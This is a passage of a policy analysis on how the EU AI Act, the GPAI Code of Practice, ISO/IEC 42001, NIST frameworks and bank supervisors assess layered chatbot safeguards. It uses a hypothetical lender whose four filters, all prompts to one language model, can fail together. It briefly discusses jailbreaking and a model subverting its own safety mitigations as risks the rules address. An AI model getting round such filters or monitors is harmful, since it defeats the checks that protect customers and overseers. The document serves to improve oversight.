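Paragraph 4 requires providers of high-risk systems to consider the "effects and possible interaction resulting from the combined application of the requirements". These are legal requirements, such as those on data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy, so the paragraph clearly covers safeguards that serve different requirements. For example, a lender should consider whether the employee who reviews the chatbot's decisions depends on the same log as the automatic monitoring. But Lender A's four filters arguably all serve the same requirement, so on a literal reading paragraph 4 doesn't cover the failures they share.

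The paragraph aims to minimise risks more effectively and to strike "an appropriate balance" in meeting the requirements. It seems to be more about trade-offs, such as logging more data, which improves oversight but reduces privacy, than about safeguards failing together. The duty to give "due consideration" is also easy to document, since a lender could write that it considered possible interactions and found none of concern.

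### Redundancy and technical documentation

Article 15 comes closest to discussing several safeguards against the same fault. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require redundancy, nor does it require a backup to survive whatever disabled the original. Lender A could run a second copy of a filter on another server and call this redundant. The copy would help if the first server crashed, but the customer with an imaginary friend would get past both filters.

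Backup plans mostly help when a component stops working. A chatbot filter usually fails while running normally, by approving something it should have blocked, so nothing triggers the backup. Article 15 requires providers to state the system's level of accuracy in its instructions for use, but it doesn't require them to state the miss rates of their safeguards, separately or together.

The article also requires protection against attacks such as tampering with training data or crafting inputs that mislead the model. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, a high-risk system that the law covers and that meets its conditions also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Regulation 2026/1744 makes this rule explicit in the AI Act. The provider of such a system faces no separate AI Act test of whether its defences against attack work together.

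Providers must record their compliance in technical documentation, which under Article 11 has to "demonstrate" that the system meets the requirements. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. They include the following:

- a description of the system's architecture, showing how its software components build on one another
- the measures for human oversight and cybersecurity
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements
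- test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- a detailed description of the risk management system.

Some of these entries require results, so a list of safeguards would not be enough. But Annex IV has no entry for the joint miss rate or for weaknesses that safeguards share. The description of the architecture is the most useful entry for finding common causes. If it is detailed enough, an assessor could see that all four of Lender A's filters call the same language model, but not how often they miss the same drafts. Smaller companies may supply less detail. Regulation 2026/1744 extends a simplified form from small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones, and the outside bodies that assess AI systems must accept the form.

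The same regulation introduced a duty to share information about failure modes. When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, as the two lenders did, the original supplier must inform it about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. A supplier that breaks this duty can now be fined. If Lender A's filters run on the chatbot's own model, the supplier might have to warn A that the model treats hypothetical questions as fiction. Suppliers can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one. Even a lender that receives a full list of failure modes has no explicit obligation to compare them across its safeguards.

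### Who checks the evidence

For most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider assesses itself through a procedure the Act calls internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements, and checks that the design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to see the test results before the system goes into use.

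Some systems need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. According to Regulation 2026/1744, the only Annex III uses this currently applies to are biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions. Providers of these systems can still choose to carry out the assessment themselves if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards.

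AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure that already applies to the product. Under the amended Article 43, including high-risk AI doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to use an outside assessor. If the product law lets manufacturers skip outside assessment when they follow harmonised standards, they can still skip it, provided they have also applied standards or official specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

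When a notified body does take part, it examines the technical documentation and can demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It could use these powers to run all of a system's safeguards on the same cases, but the Act doesn't specifically require it to. The lenders don't face this review, because credit scoring doesn't require a notified body.

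The national authorities that enforce the Act can still demand a provider's documentation later. For banks and other regulated lenders, that authority will usually be the financial supervisor. But if a provider assesses its own system, outsiders might not examine how its safeguards can fail together until after such a failure.

### Harmonised standards

Most companies will want more detailed instructions than Article 9 gives, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply them. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that manufacturers who rely on standards cited there are "automatically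 deemed compliant" with the corresponding legislation. This presumption of conformity, as lawyers call it, applies only to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the cited standards cover, according to the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*.

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the Act's harmonised standards, according to an October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service. Only one standard had appeared by then, and the rest were still in development.

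That standard is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal through an implementing decision that took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers quality management systems, and BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) ties it to Article 17. An assessor can use it to establish that a lender has procedures for managing risks and testing its chatbot, and that staff follow them. Lender A could have these procedures, follow them fully, and still let through 5% of unlawful drafts. Following EN 18286 gives no presumption that the remaining risk is acceptable under Article 9.

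Meeting the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 isn't enough to show compliance either. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the earlier draft, Smith reports that the EU left ISO/IEC 42001 out of the set of harmonised standards because the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the Commission, found that it was not fully aligned with the Act.

A harmonised standard for Article 9 would matter much more here. CEN and CENELEC are drafting one, prEN 18228. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that they finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. The Serbian standards institute dates the enquiry stage from May to July 2026 (ISS, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), and the German institute took comments until 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). Because the standard is still a draft,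 it gives no presumption of conformity yet, and its wording may change.

The contents list of CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows separate clauses on verifying risk control measures, evaluating residual risk, the completeness of risk control, and evaluating the overall residual risk. The overall evaluation comes after the individual controls, so it looks like an obvious point for providers to test all their safeguards together. The clauses are behind a paywall, but the introduction, scope and many of the definitions are free to read, and they leave providers a lot of freedom.

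The scope states that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but that the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A lender could set its limit at 1% of unlawful drafts or at 10%. CEN-CENELEC define verification as confirming with objective evidence that a control fulfils specified requirements. They define objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something", which may come from a test, an inspection or a review of documents. If a lender's specification requires only that a filter check every draft, logs showing that it does so would verify the control. The lender would need evidence of the filter's miss rate or the joint miss rate only if its specification covered them.

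"Completeness" may also require less than the word suggests. The draft standard, prEN 18228, takes some of its definitions from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. In ISO 14971, the completeness check confirms that the manufacturer has considered the risks from every hazardous situation it identified. If prEN 18228 uses the word in the same way, a lender could pass by showing at least one control for each hazard. That test is better than counting filters, but it doesn't measure how many drafts get past them.

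The definition of "state of the art" could make it harder to require joint testing. CEN-CENELEC defines it as what people in the field have "currently and generally accepted as good practice", which need not include experimental research. The measurements by Yang and by Alotaibi and Ahmed are recent research, so a provider could argue that testing safeguards for shared failures is not yet generally accepted practice. That argument would have some force until more companies do such testing. It would not justify multiplying miss rates, though, because engineers have known since the 1980s that separately built programs can fail together.

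It may be unreasonable to expect a general standard to set the acceptable level of risk, because it has to cover both exam marking and credit scoring. In a white paper on the technical basis of these standards, Galisai (2026) proposes that general standards define the process and the form of the evidence, while sector profiles specify thresholds and acceptance criteria. A credit-scoring profile could set the highest acceptable joint miss rate for discriminatory advice. Until such profiles exist, providers choose their own thresholds.

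In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how the standards organisations work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters to outsiders because the definition of a word such as "verification" may determine what most providers have to test.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that many products run on, including chatbots like the lenders'. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models can use a voluntary Code of Practice to comply. Independent experts drafted the Code's chapter on safety and security, assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would need it. The Future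 of Life Institute reproduces the chapter as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Companies that sign the Code commit to deciding in advance how much risk they will accept. Under Measure 4.1, they define measurable risk tiers based mainly on a model's capabilities, such as how much it could help someone build a weapon. They must then justify how their criteria ensure that each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, they may not proceed until they have dealt with it.

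The criteria must include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about how well the safeguards work, for instance because of "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". A company that relies on several mitigations would therefore be wise to ask whether one attack could circumvent them all. The Code specifies the size of the margin only as "appropriate for the systemic risk", and companies may express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate". A company that assumes its safeguards fail independently could report a generous margin that disappears once the overlap between their weaknesses is known.

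Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). This is a clearer demand for evidence about attacks than anything in Article 9. The measure's examples of safeguards include filtering inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. Another example, defending against a model's ability to subvert its other safety mitigations, concerns dependence between safeguards. The measure doesn't set a number of safeguards or require them to be of different kinds.

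The Code lets outsiders check more than the procedure for credit scoring does. Under Measure 3.5, companies give independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. An evaluator can measure the combined effect of the mitigations by running the same attacks on both versions. Finding out which mitigations overlap would require switching them off one at a time, which the measure doesn't provide for. The duty to give access lapses if the company shows that its model is at least as safe as another that meets the Code's conditions for comparison.

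Before releasing a model, companies must also send the AI Office a report that justifies their decision and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This report would be a good place to name a common cause of failure, for example that two filters share a base model and one successful attack would defeat both. The Code doesn't explicitly require companies to look for such conditions among their safeguards. More detailed guidance has started to appear on other commitments. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) contains a checklist for assigning risk oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance within a company. A company can fill all these roles without learning the joint miss rate of its safeguards.

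Signing the Code has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard because, according to Regulation 2026/1744, codes of practice give no presumption of conformity. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing.

### Does the Act already require joint evidence?

There is a good case that the Act requires providers to account for shared failures, even though it doesn't mention them. A provider must bring the residual risk from each hazard to an acceptable level, test the system against probabilistic thresholds, and document that it complies. If Lender A documented only four separate miss rates, it would not show how much risk remains, because any sound estimate of that risk includes shared failures.

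The case that the Act does not require providers to test filters together rests on its procedures. The lender decides what risk is acceptable, which metrics to use and where to set the thresholds, and then assesses its own compliance. A document that lists four filters, explains their purposes and records a separate test of each would look complete against Annex IV. To object, a court or regulator would have to infer a duty to test the filters together from general words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate". Under Article 8, providers meet the requirements in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which does not clearly include joint testing.

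A newer part of the Act is more explicit about results. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited companies from offering AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" this. The accompanying recital in Regulation 2026/1744 lists many possible safeguards, from cleaning the training data to filtering content. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, even when users foreseeably try to get round them. A long list of safeguards would not meet that test if users could easily defeat them all in the same way. Recitals guide interpretation but don't bind by themselves, and this one concerns only the new prohibition, but it is the clearest sign in the amended Act that a set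 of safeguards should be judged by its combined result.

Article 9 seems better interpreted as requiring joint evidence, but in practice a documented list will probably suffice, at least at first. Nobody has yet enforced the high-risk requirements, and the final wording of prEN 18228 or the Commission's planned guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 could change this assessment.

On the scale of evidence from level 1 (a safeguard exists) to level 5 (it reduces risk together with the others), the position is roughly this:

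| | Level implied by the rules | Who checks before release | Level the check is sure to cover | Level the checker could demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring and most other Annex III uses | 5 | The provider itself | 2 | No outside checker |
| High-risk systems that need a notified body | 5 | A notified body | 2 | 5 |
| General-purpose models under the Code of Practice | 5 for overall systemic risk | The provider, with a report to the AI Office | 2, plus some evidence of robustness to attack | 5, if evaluators compare versions with and without safeguards |

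The certain level is only 2 because Annex IV requires test reports but lets the provider decide whether the tests cover its safeguards. A careful lender will go further anyway, but Lender A has little reason to, because it looks better than its competitor at every level up to 3.

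## What do ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework examine?

Organisations that the AI Act doesn't bind, or doesn't bind yet, can show that they manage AI responsibly by using voluntary frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, both from 2023. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's framework has no certificate, so organisations that adopt it judge their own work.

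### Certification step by step

Like EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 covers a management system rather than a product. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard for certifiers, defines an AI management system as the elements with which an organisation establishes "policies and objectives, as well as processes to achieve those objectives" (ISO/IEC, 2025). A lender that wants a certificate must show that it has such processes and follows them.

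The lender first assesses the risks of its AI systems and decides how to treat each one, for example by reducing or accepting it. It then chooses the controls that the treatment needs, and only afterwards compares them with Annex A, the standard's reference list of 38 controls under nine objectives. The comparison is meant to catch anything relevant that the lender overlooked, and no organisation has to implement all 38 controls, according to *ISO 42001 Controls*, a guide by the compliance vendor Konfirmity. If the lender needs a control that isn't in Annex A, it must document and justify the addition, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*.

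The result is a Statement of Applicability. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, another vendor's guide, describes this as a list of every Annex A control that states whether each one applies and why. The reasons depend on the business, so a control that is critical for a firm that makes credit decisions with AI may be irrelevant to a team that only uses AI to search its own documents. The lender's management also has to approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

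Most Annex A controls concern the organisation's conduct, such as whether it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and assesses how its systems affect people. Under the control on verification and validation, the organisation defines how it will test its AI systems and by what criteria. No control is specifically about filters on a chatbot's answers. Annex A is therefore useful for finding what an organisation has neglected, such as making someone responsible for a chatbot. An organisation with more applicable controls attends to more subjects, but it doesn't necessarily have more protection against any one harm.

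### Lender A's Statement of Applicability

Lender A could mention its four filters as evidence under a broader control on operating and monitoring AI systems, or it could enter them as a control of its own. Suppose that both lenders do the latter and use the columns in Aona's *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability Template*. Their entries might look like this:

| Column | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
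| Control | Screening of the chatbot's conversations | Screening of the chatbot's conversations |
| Applicable | Yes | Yes |
| Justification | The risk assessment identified unlawful credit advice | The risk assessment identified unlawful credit advice |
| Status | Implemented, four filters | Implemented, two filters |
| Evidence reference | Settings and logs of four filters | Settings and logs of two filters |
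| Owner | Head of online lending | Head of online lending |

Both entries would be accurate, but they would omit each filter's 10% miss rate, the share of unlawful drafts that get past all of a chatbot's filters (5% for A and 1.4% for B), and how many harmless conversations the filters block. An auditor who wanted to know which chatbot was safer could only compare the number of filters, which is four for A and two for B.

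A's entry doesn't show that all four filters are prompts to one language model either. The model's name probably appears elsewhere in the lender's file, because Annex A also has controls on documenting the tools and other resources an AI system uses. An attentive auditor could connect the two entries, but the Statement has no column for dependencies between controls.

A control listed as applicable in the Statement may not even exist yet. In Aona's example, a company logs conversations with its customer chatbot but hasn't started logging two internal tools, so it marks the control "In progress". Aona says this isn't a failure, because auditors prefer a realistic Statement with a credible plan to one that shows every control as finished. That seems sensible, since a rule against unfinished controls would encourage organisations to hide them. However, a customer who counts the applicable controls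 may include some that are only planned.

### What auditors sample

Certification audits have two stages. In Stage 1, auditors mainly examine documents, and the Statement is among the first they review, according to CertPro's *ISO 42001 Controls List*. In Stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to check whether the organisation does what its documents describe.

A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement of the standard or of the organisation's own rules. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. SureCloud gives the example of excluding an Annex A control without a credible reason. At Lender A, a filter that was off for two weeks without anyone noticing would probably also be major. A joint miss rate of 5% would not be a nonconformity in itself, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on it. But if the lender had set its own limit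 of 2% for the whole chatbot, the auditor could ask for the test result and object to the 5%.

Auditors are unlikely to discover the problem by sampling conversations. Suppose A's chatbot has 100,000 conversations a year, of which 50 end in unlawful advice. An auditor who draws 60 at random has about a 3% chance of finding any of the 50 (1 − 0.9995⁶⁰). The logs for all 60 will show four filters running as they should, which is good evidence that the safeguards operate (level 3) but almost no evidence about what they miss.

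ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers, in July 2025. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), this certification market is new, and the standard sets specific competence criteria for it. The published standard's contents list (ISO/IEC, 2025) includes clauses on conflicts of interest, technical competence, sampling across several sites and surveillance after certification, as well as a mandatory annex on audit time.

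Under the final draft, which might differ from the published wording, a certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions. An auditor who noticed that A's filters share a model could therefore say so, but could not tell the lender to replace three of them with a fixed set of rules.

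The draft also requires certifiers to define the knowledge that an audit team needs for each client. Its examples of technical areas include natural language processing and fraud detection. So a team that audits Lender A should include someone who understands language models, though no single auditor needs every skill. That person might well suspect that four prompts to one model would fail together. Certifiers calculate audit time by counting the people who work on the client's AI systems and then adjusting for other factors. Testing the filters on the same thousand drafts would take extra time, and a certifier has little reason to spend it when the standard doesn't require the test.

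ISO/IEC 42006 does a lot to keep assessors independent. Its rules could prevent a certifier from approving safeguards it designed itself, which is a danger in a young market where few firms have the expertise.

### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is for voluntary use by organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions, which contain 72 subcategories that each describe an outcome.

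| Function | Subcategories | Subject | Example at a lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Policies, responsibilities and culture | Executives take responsibility for decisions about the chatbot's risks |
| Map | 18 | The system's context and possible effects | Staff estimate how often customers could get unlawful advice and how much it would harm them |
| Measure | 22 | Tests and metrics | Staff test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards |
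| Manage | 13 | Priorities, responses and monitoring | The lender decides whether to release the chatbot and prepares a way to switch it off |

The Govern function applies throughout the other three, and most users would then start with Map before moving to Measure or Manage. NIST writes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may select only some of the categories and subcategories. Two lenders can therefore both truthfully say they use the framework even if they have done quite different things.

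The subcategory Map 4.2 is close to an inventory of safeguards. Under it, organisations identify and document the internal risk controls "for components of the AI system", including technology from other companies. If Lender A arranged its controls by component, it would see all four filters listed beside the same language model. That list would reveal more about common causes than the Statement of Applicability does, without any testing. But Map 4.2 doesn't require organisations to ask what happens to the other controls when the component fails.

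Govern 6.2 covers one consequence of relying on a shared component by calling for contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party AI systems. If the supplier's model went offline, Lender A would lose all four filters at once, and a contingency plan might shut down the chatbot until they returned. Like the backups in Article 15 of the AI Act, the plan would help less if the filters kept running but let through what they should block.

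### Effectiveness and residual risk

Unlike Annex A, the NIST framework directly addresses whether controls work. Under Measure 1.2, organisations should regularly assess the "effectiveness of existing controls", including reports of errors and effects on communities. This corresponds at least to level 4, a safeguard's effect on risk when assessed alone. The phrase could also cover the controls' combined effect, but NIST doesn't specify.

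The framework's online companion, the Playbook, doesn't settle the question. Its *Measure* section suggests assessing metrics and controls throughout a system's life, but it describes no method for assessing controls. Most of the other suggestions for Measure 1.2 are about metrics, error reports and feedback. If Lender A tests each filter separately every quarter and finds a 10% miss rate each time, it has reasonably followed the advice.

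Measure 1.3 calls for assessments to involve internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". A lender can therefore use its own staff, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires an outside body. The Playbook suggests checking that testers have enough independence and standing in the organisation to do their job. Here, as in ISO/IEC 42006, independence refers to people, not safeguards.

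However, the Playbook's explanation of Measure 1.3 also contains advice that would help find failures that safeguards share. It recommends measurements that go beyond averages and look at "pockets of failures" where the consequences may be serious. In the earlier example, both filters tend to miss subtle drafts. A lender will see this pattern if it reports each filter's results by type of draft, but not if it reports only the average miss rate. It will then have good reason to suspect that the same subtle drafts get past both filters, which it can confirm by comparing their results draft by draft.

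The introduction to the NIST framework's Measure function recommends considering how far each type of measurement gives "unique and meaningful information" about the risks, which is similar to testing them for overlap. A lender could test its filters the same way, by counting the unlawful drafts that each one stops and all the others miss. The framework has no subcategory that calls for this test of safeguards.

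Measure 2.6 comes closest to level 5. It describes a system that the organisation has shown to be safe and whose "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". The system includes its filters, so an honest demonstration has to cover what gets past all of them. Each organisation sets its own tolerance under Map 1.5. If both lenders chose the 2% limit from the AI Act example, Lender B would again pass and Lender A would fail.

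But if Lender A only multiplied its four miss rates, it would conclude that it was far below its tolerance, and it could document the calculation neatly. Measure 2.6 rules out this conclusion only if someone asks how the lender demonstrated it. The related Measure 2.3 says that performance or "assurance criteria" should hold in conditions similar to those of real use. This supports testing the complete chatbot over calculating its safety from the parts, but Measure 2.3 also allows qualitative measures.

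Manage 1.4 adds a duty to document residual risks to buyers of the system and its end users. NIST defines these as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which is an unfortunate phrase. Read literally, it excludes any risk for which the lender has a safeguard, however poor, and Lender A could leave out unlawful advice altogether. NIST probably means whatever remains of each risk after mitigation, the usual sense of residual risk. The sum can then be written:

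expected harm per year = N₁J₁S₁ + N₂J₂S₂ + …

For each type of harm, N is the number of harmful cases a year before any safeguard acts, J is the joint miss rate of the safeguards against it, and S is the average damage per case. Adding the terms is valid even if different harms tend to occur together, because averages add regardless of correlation. The sum doesn't show how likely an exceptionally bad year is, which does depend on the correlation between harms. Any error in J, including the one Lender A makes if it multiplies its safeguards' miss rates, changes that harm's term by the same proportion.

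### Profiles and revisions

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and industries through profiles, and the financial sector has its own adaptation. The most relevant profile for a chatbot is the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which covers 12 risks and suggests about 200 actions. NIST numbers the actions by subcategory, so GV-1.1-001 is the first action under Govern 1.1, as shown in The Art of Service's online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST also marks the risks that each action addresses. A lender could therefore group the actions that address one risk and look for what they have in common, but it could also work through the list in order and count the ones it had completed.

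NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a post on the risk-management blog RiskTemplate, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove certain language, but the framework's four functions will stay. NIST plans to update the Playbook after the revision. In April 2026, it also released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

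A draft framework from August 2026 may matter more for joint testing. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes its four-stage method, the TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). Organisations use the method to build evaluations for their own purposes instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A lender could use it to design a test in which all its filters read the same drafts. But the lender chooses the objectives at the start, so it could instead design a test that checks only each filter's accuracy.

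NIST is also extending its cybersecurity guidance to AI. It published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* in December 2025 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) reports that NIST expects organisations to use this profile together with its general Cybersecurity Framework and the AI Risk Management Framework. A company that does so will have three sets of outcomes to document. Some of the same safeguards will probably appear under all three, so a single filter could look like several in the company's documentation.

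### Diversity in NIST's security catalogue

NIST's explicit advice on diverse safeguards is in an older document, SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. Under its entry on defence in depth, PL-8(1), organisations place controls in several layers so that the controls reinforce each other. Under PL-8(2), on supplier diversity, they obtain the controls in different layers from different suppliers. Under SC-29, on heterogeneity, they use "a diverse set of information technologies" for the parts of a system that they select.

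NIST's reason for heterogeneity, given in CSF Tools' *SC-29*, is that it protects against "common mode failures" (roughly, common-cause failures), including those that attackers cause through a supplier. Lender A lacks the diversity specified in SC-29, since it would be hard to claim that four prompts to one model are a diverse set of technologies, as Lender B's fixed rules and language model clearly are.

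Supplier diversity is a weaker test of independence for AI filters than for antivirus software. NIST's discussion of the control, in myctrl.tools' *PL-8(2) Security and Privacy Architectures*, uses antivirus software as its example. Vendors update their products at different times and have different priorities, so one product may recognise a virus that another doesn't yet detect. This reasoning depends on different suppliers having different blind spots, which was mostly untrue of the AI judges that Yang tested. Lender A could also buy its four filters from four suppliers who all use the same underlying model.

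NIST's supply chain guidance gives another reason to have several suppliers. According to myctrl.tools' *PL-8(2) Supplier Diversity*, a company should plan to replace a supplier that goes out of business or breaks its contract. Such a plan better prepares the lender to lose a filter, but it doesn't protect the lender when all its filters are running but wrong.

Few organisations have to consider SC-29, because it is optional even for high-impact systems. US federal agencies start from NIST's baseline sets of controls, three for systems where a security breach would have a low, moderate or high impact and one for privacy. CSF Tools lists SC-29 in none of the four. Supplier diversity seems to have some use in defence, since myctrl.tools labels the control for it, PL-8(2), with Impact Levels 5 and 6, which the US Department of Defense uses for its more sensitive cloud services.

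There are good reasons not to require diversity everywhere. Two technologies cost more to run than one, and staff have to configure and update both. Yang's results for cloud systems also showed that a second check of a different kind can be worse than a copy of the first if it misses too much. But because SC-29 is outside the baselines, an organisation has to think of common-mode failures before it finds the control for them.

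NIST's new overlays for AI could correct this. An overlay is a selection of SP 800-53 controls for a particular kind of system, with advice on how to apply them. In a draft outline for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the moderate baseline and proposes further controls. These include checking inputs, filtering outputs and failing safely, but not PL-8(1), PL-8(2) or SC-29. NIST warns that the list is incomplete, so it may add those three later.

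The input and output checks may share a weakness, such as a language that neither can process. An overlay that selects both checks without SC-29 would add two entries to a lender's list but still let the lender run both on one model.

As of October 2026, NIST had not published the overlay for generative AI, which would cover chatbots. The latest draft on the project's page was still the January outline. The page is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order in September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 and says organisations will be able to borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them.

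### Management systems and safe products

People who work with these frameworks may object that neither was meant to certify that a product is safe, and the texts support this. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or similar cover, and a note explains that this is for damage from failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 and "is not product liability". In its description of the standard, ISO promises customers confidence that certified organisations meet the expectations in ISO/IEC 42001, but it doesn't promise that their chatbots rarely give unlawful advice. NIST presents its framework as a way to improve how organisations take trustworthiness into account.

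A management system also makes joint testing easier. A certified lender should have an owner for each filter, logs of what each one decided, and a procedure for correcting faults. If a lawyer labelled a sample of drafts as lawful or unlawful, the lender could use those logs to calculate the joint miss rate in an afternoon. A lender without logs would have to set up logging first. Organisations that can't yet say who is responsible for their chatbot probably gain more from ISO/IEC 42001 than from studying how their filters' errors correlate.

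The objection is weaker against the way companies may use the results. The software company SAP offers customers a Statement of Applicability that outlines the controls it has implemented and compares them with Annex A. This is useful for understanding how SAP manages AI, but a buyer who compares two suppliers' Statements will see which controls each has, not how much harm their products cause. Buyers can also ask for test results, but those in a hurry may treat the certificate as evidence about harm, which the certifier never examined.

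Management certificates can also be used to assess products. ISO confirms that ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of wider schemes that certify AI products under ISO/IEC 17065, and according to the final draft, reusing the management certificate avoids "double tests". Reuse makes sense for evidence that the certifier has already examined, such as whether the lender keeps logs. It would be a mistake for the filters' miss rates, because the certificate doesn't require anyone to have tested them. A product scheme that accepts the certificate should therefore require its own test of the complete system.

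The concern with NIST is that its voluntary advice will become a standard of care. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could treat the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for diligence. KPMG makes a similar prediction. Both are forecasts about a preliminary draft. If they are right, companies will want evidence they can produce quickly after an incident, such as a table that matches safeguards to NIST's outcomes. A company that has measured a 5% joint miss rate may worry that the figure will be used against it in court.

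### Evidence required and evidence checked

ISO/IEC 42001's requirements and its audits are both mostly at level 3. Certified organisations have to explain why they chose their controls and show that they operate them, and an outside auditor checks a sample of the evidence. The auditor considers evidence at level 4 or 5 only if the organisation has set a target for the miss rate of one filter or of the whole chatbot. A lender that sets a strict target therefore risks more nonconformities than one that sets none, so it has a reason to keep its criteria modest.

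The NIST framework is more demanding as written. Measure 1.2 corresponds to level 4, and Measure 2.6 implies level 5. But the framework itself provides for no outside check at any level, and an organisation can omit both subcategories and still use the rest. In SP 800-53, SC-29 and PL-8(2) require diversity in the design, so an assessor could verify them at level 2 by looking at which technologies and suppliers a lender uses. The assessor would not learn how often those diverse safeguards still miss the same drafts, and would check the controls only if the lender, or someone with authority over it, had selected them.

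## How do bank regulators judge AI safeguards?

Bank supervisors have authority over lenders that neither NIST nor an ISO certifier has. Their examiners can read a bank's internal files, question its staff and press it to fix any problems they find. They also have long experience with a similar risk, because banks have relied for decades on statistical models to approve loans and estimate losses, and those models can all be wrong at once.

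Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their approach to AI grew out of model risk management, the practice of controlling the harm that wrong or misused models can do.

### Model risk management

The Federal Reserve and the OCC described this practice in April 2011 in guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017 with technical changes, and its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) reproduces the text.

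A bank that has a model for predicting which borrowers will default, for example, enters it in an inventory of all its models. Before the bank relies on the model, validators examine whether its theory and data suit the bank's customers. Once it is in use, staff monitor whether it still works as products and markets change. They also compare its predictions with what happened, which gives evidence at level 4. If the model predicted that 2% of a group would default and 4% did, someone has to find out why. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review each model at least once a year. They were to keep a model with significant deficiencies out of use, or use it only under tight constraints.

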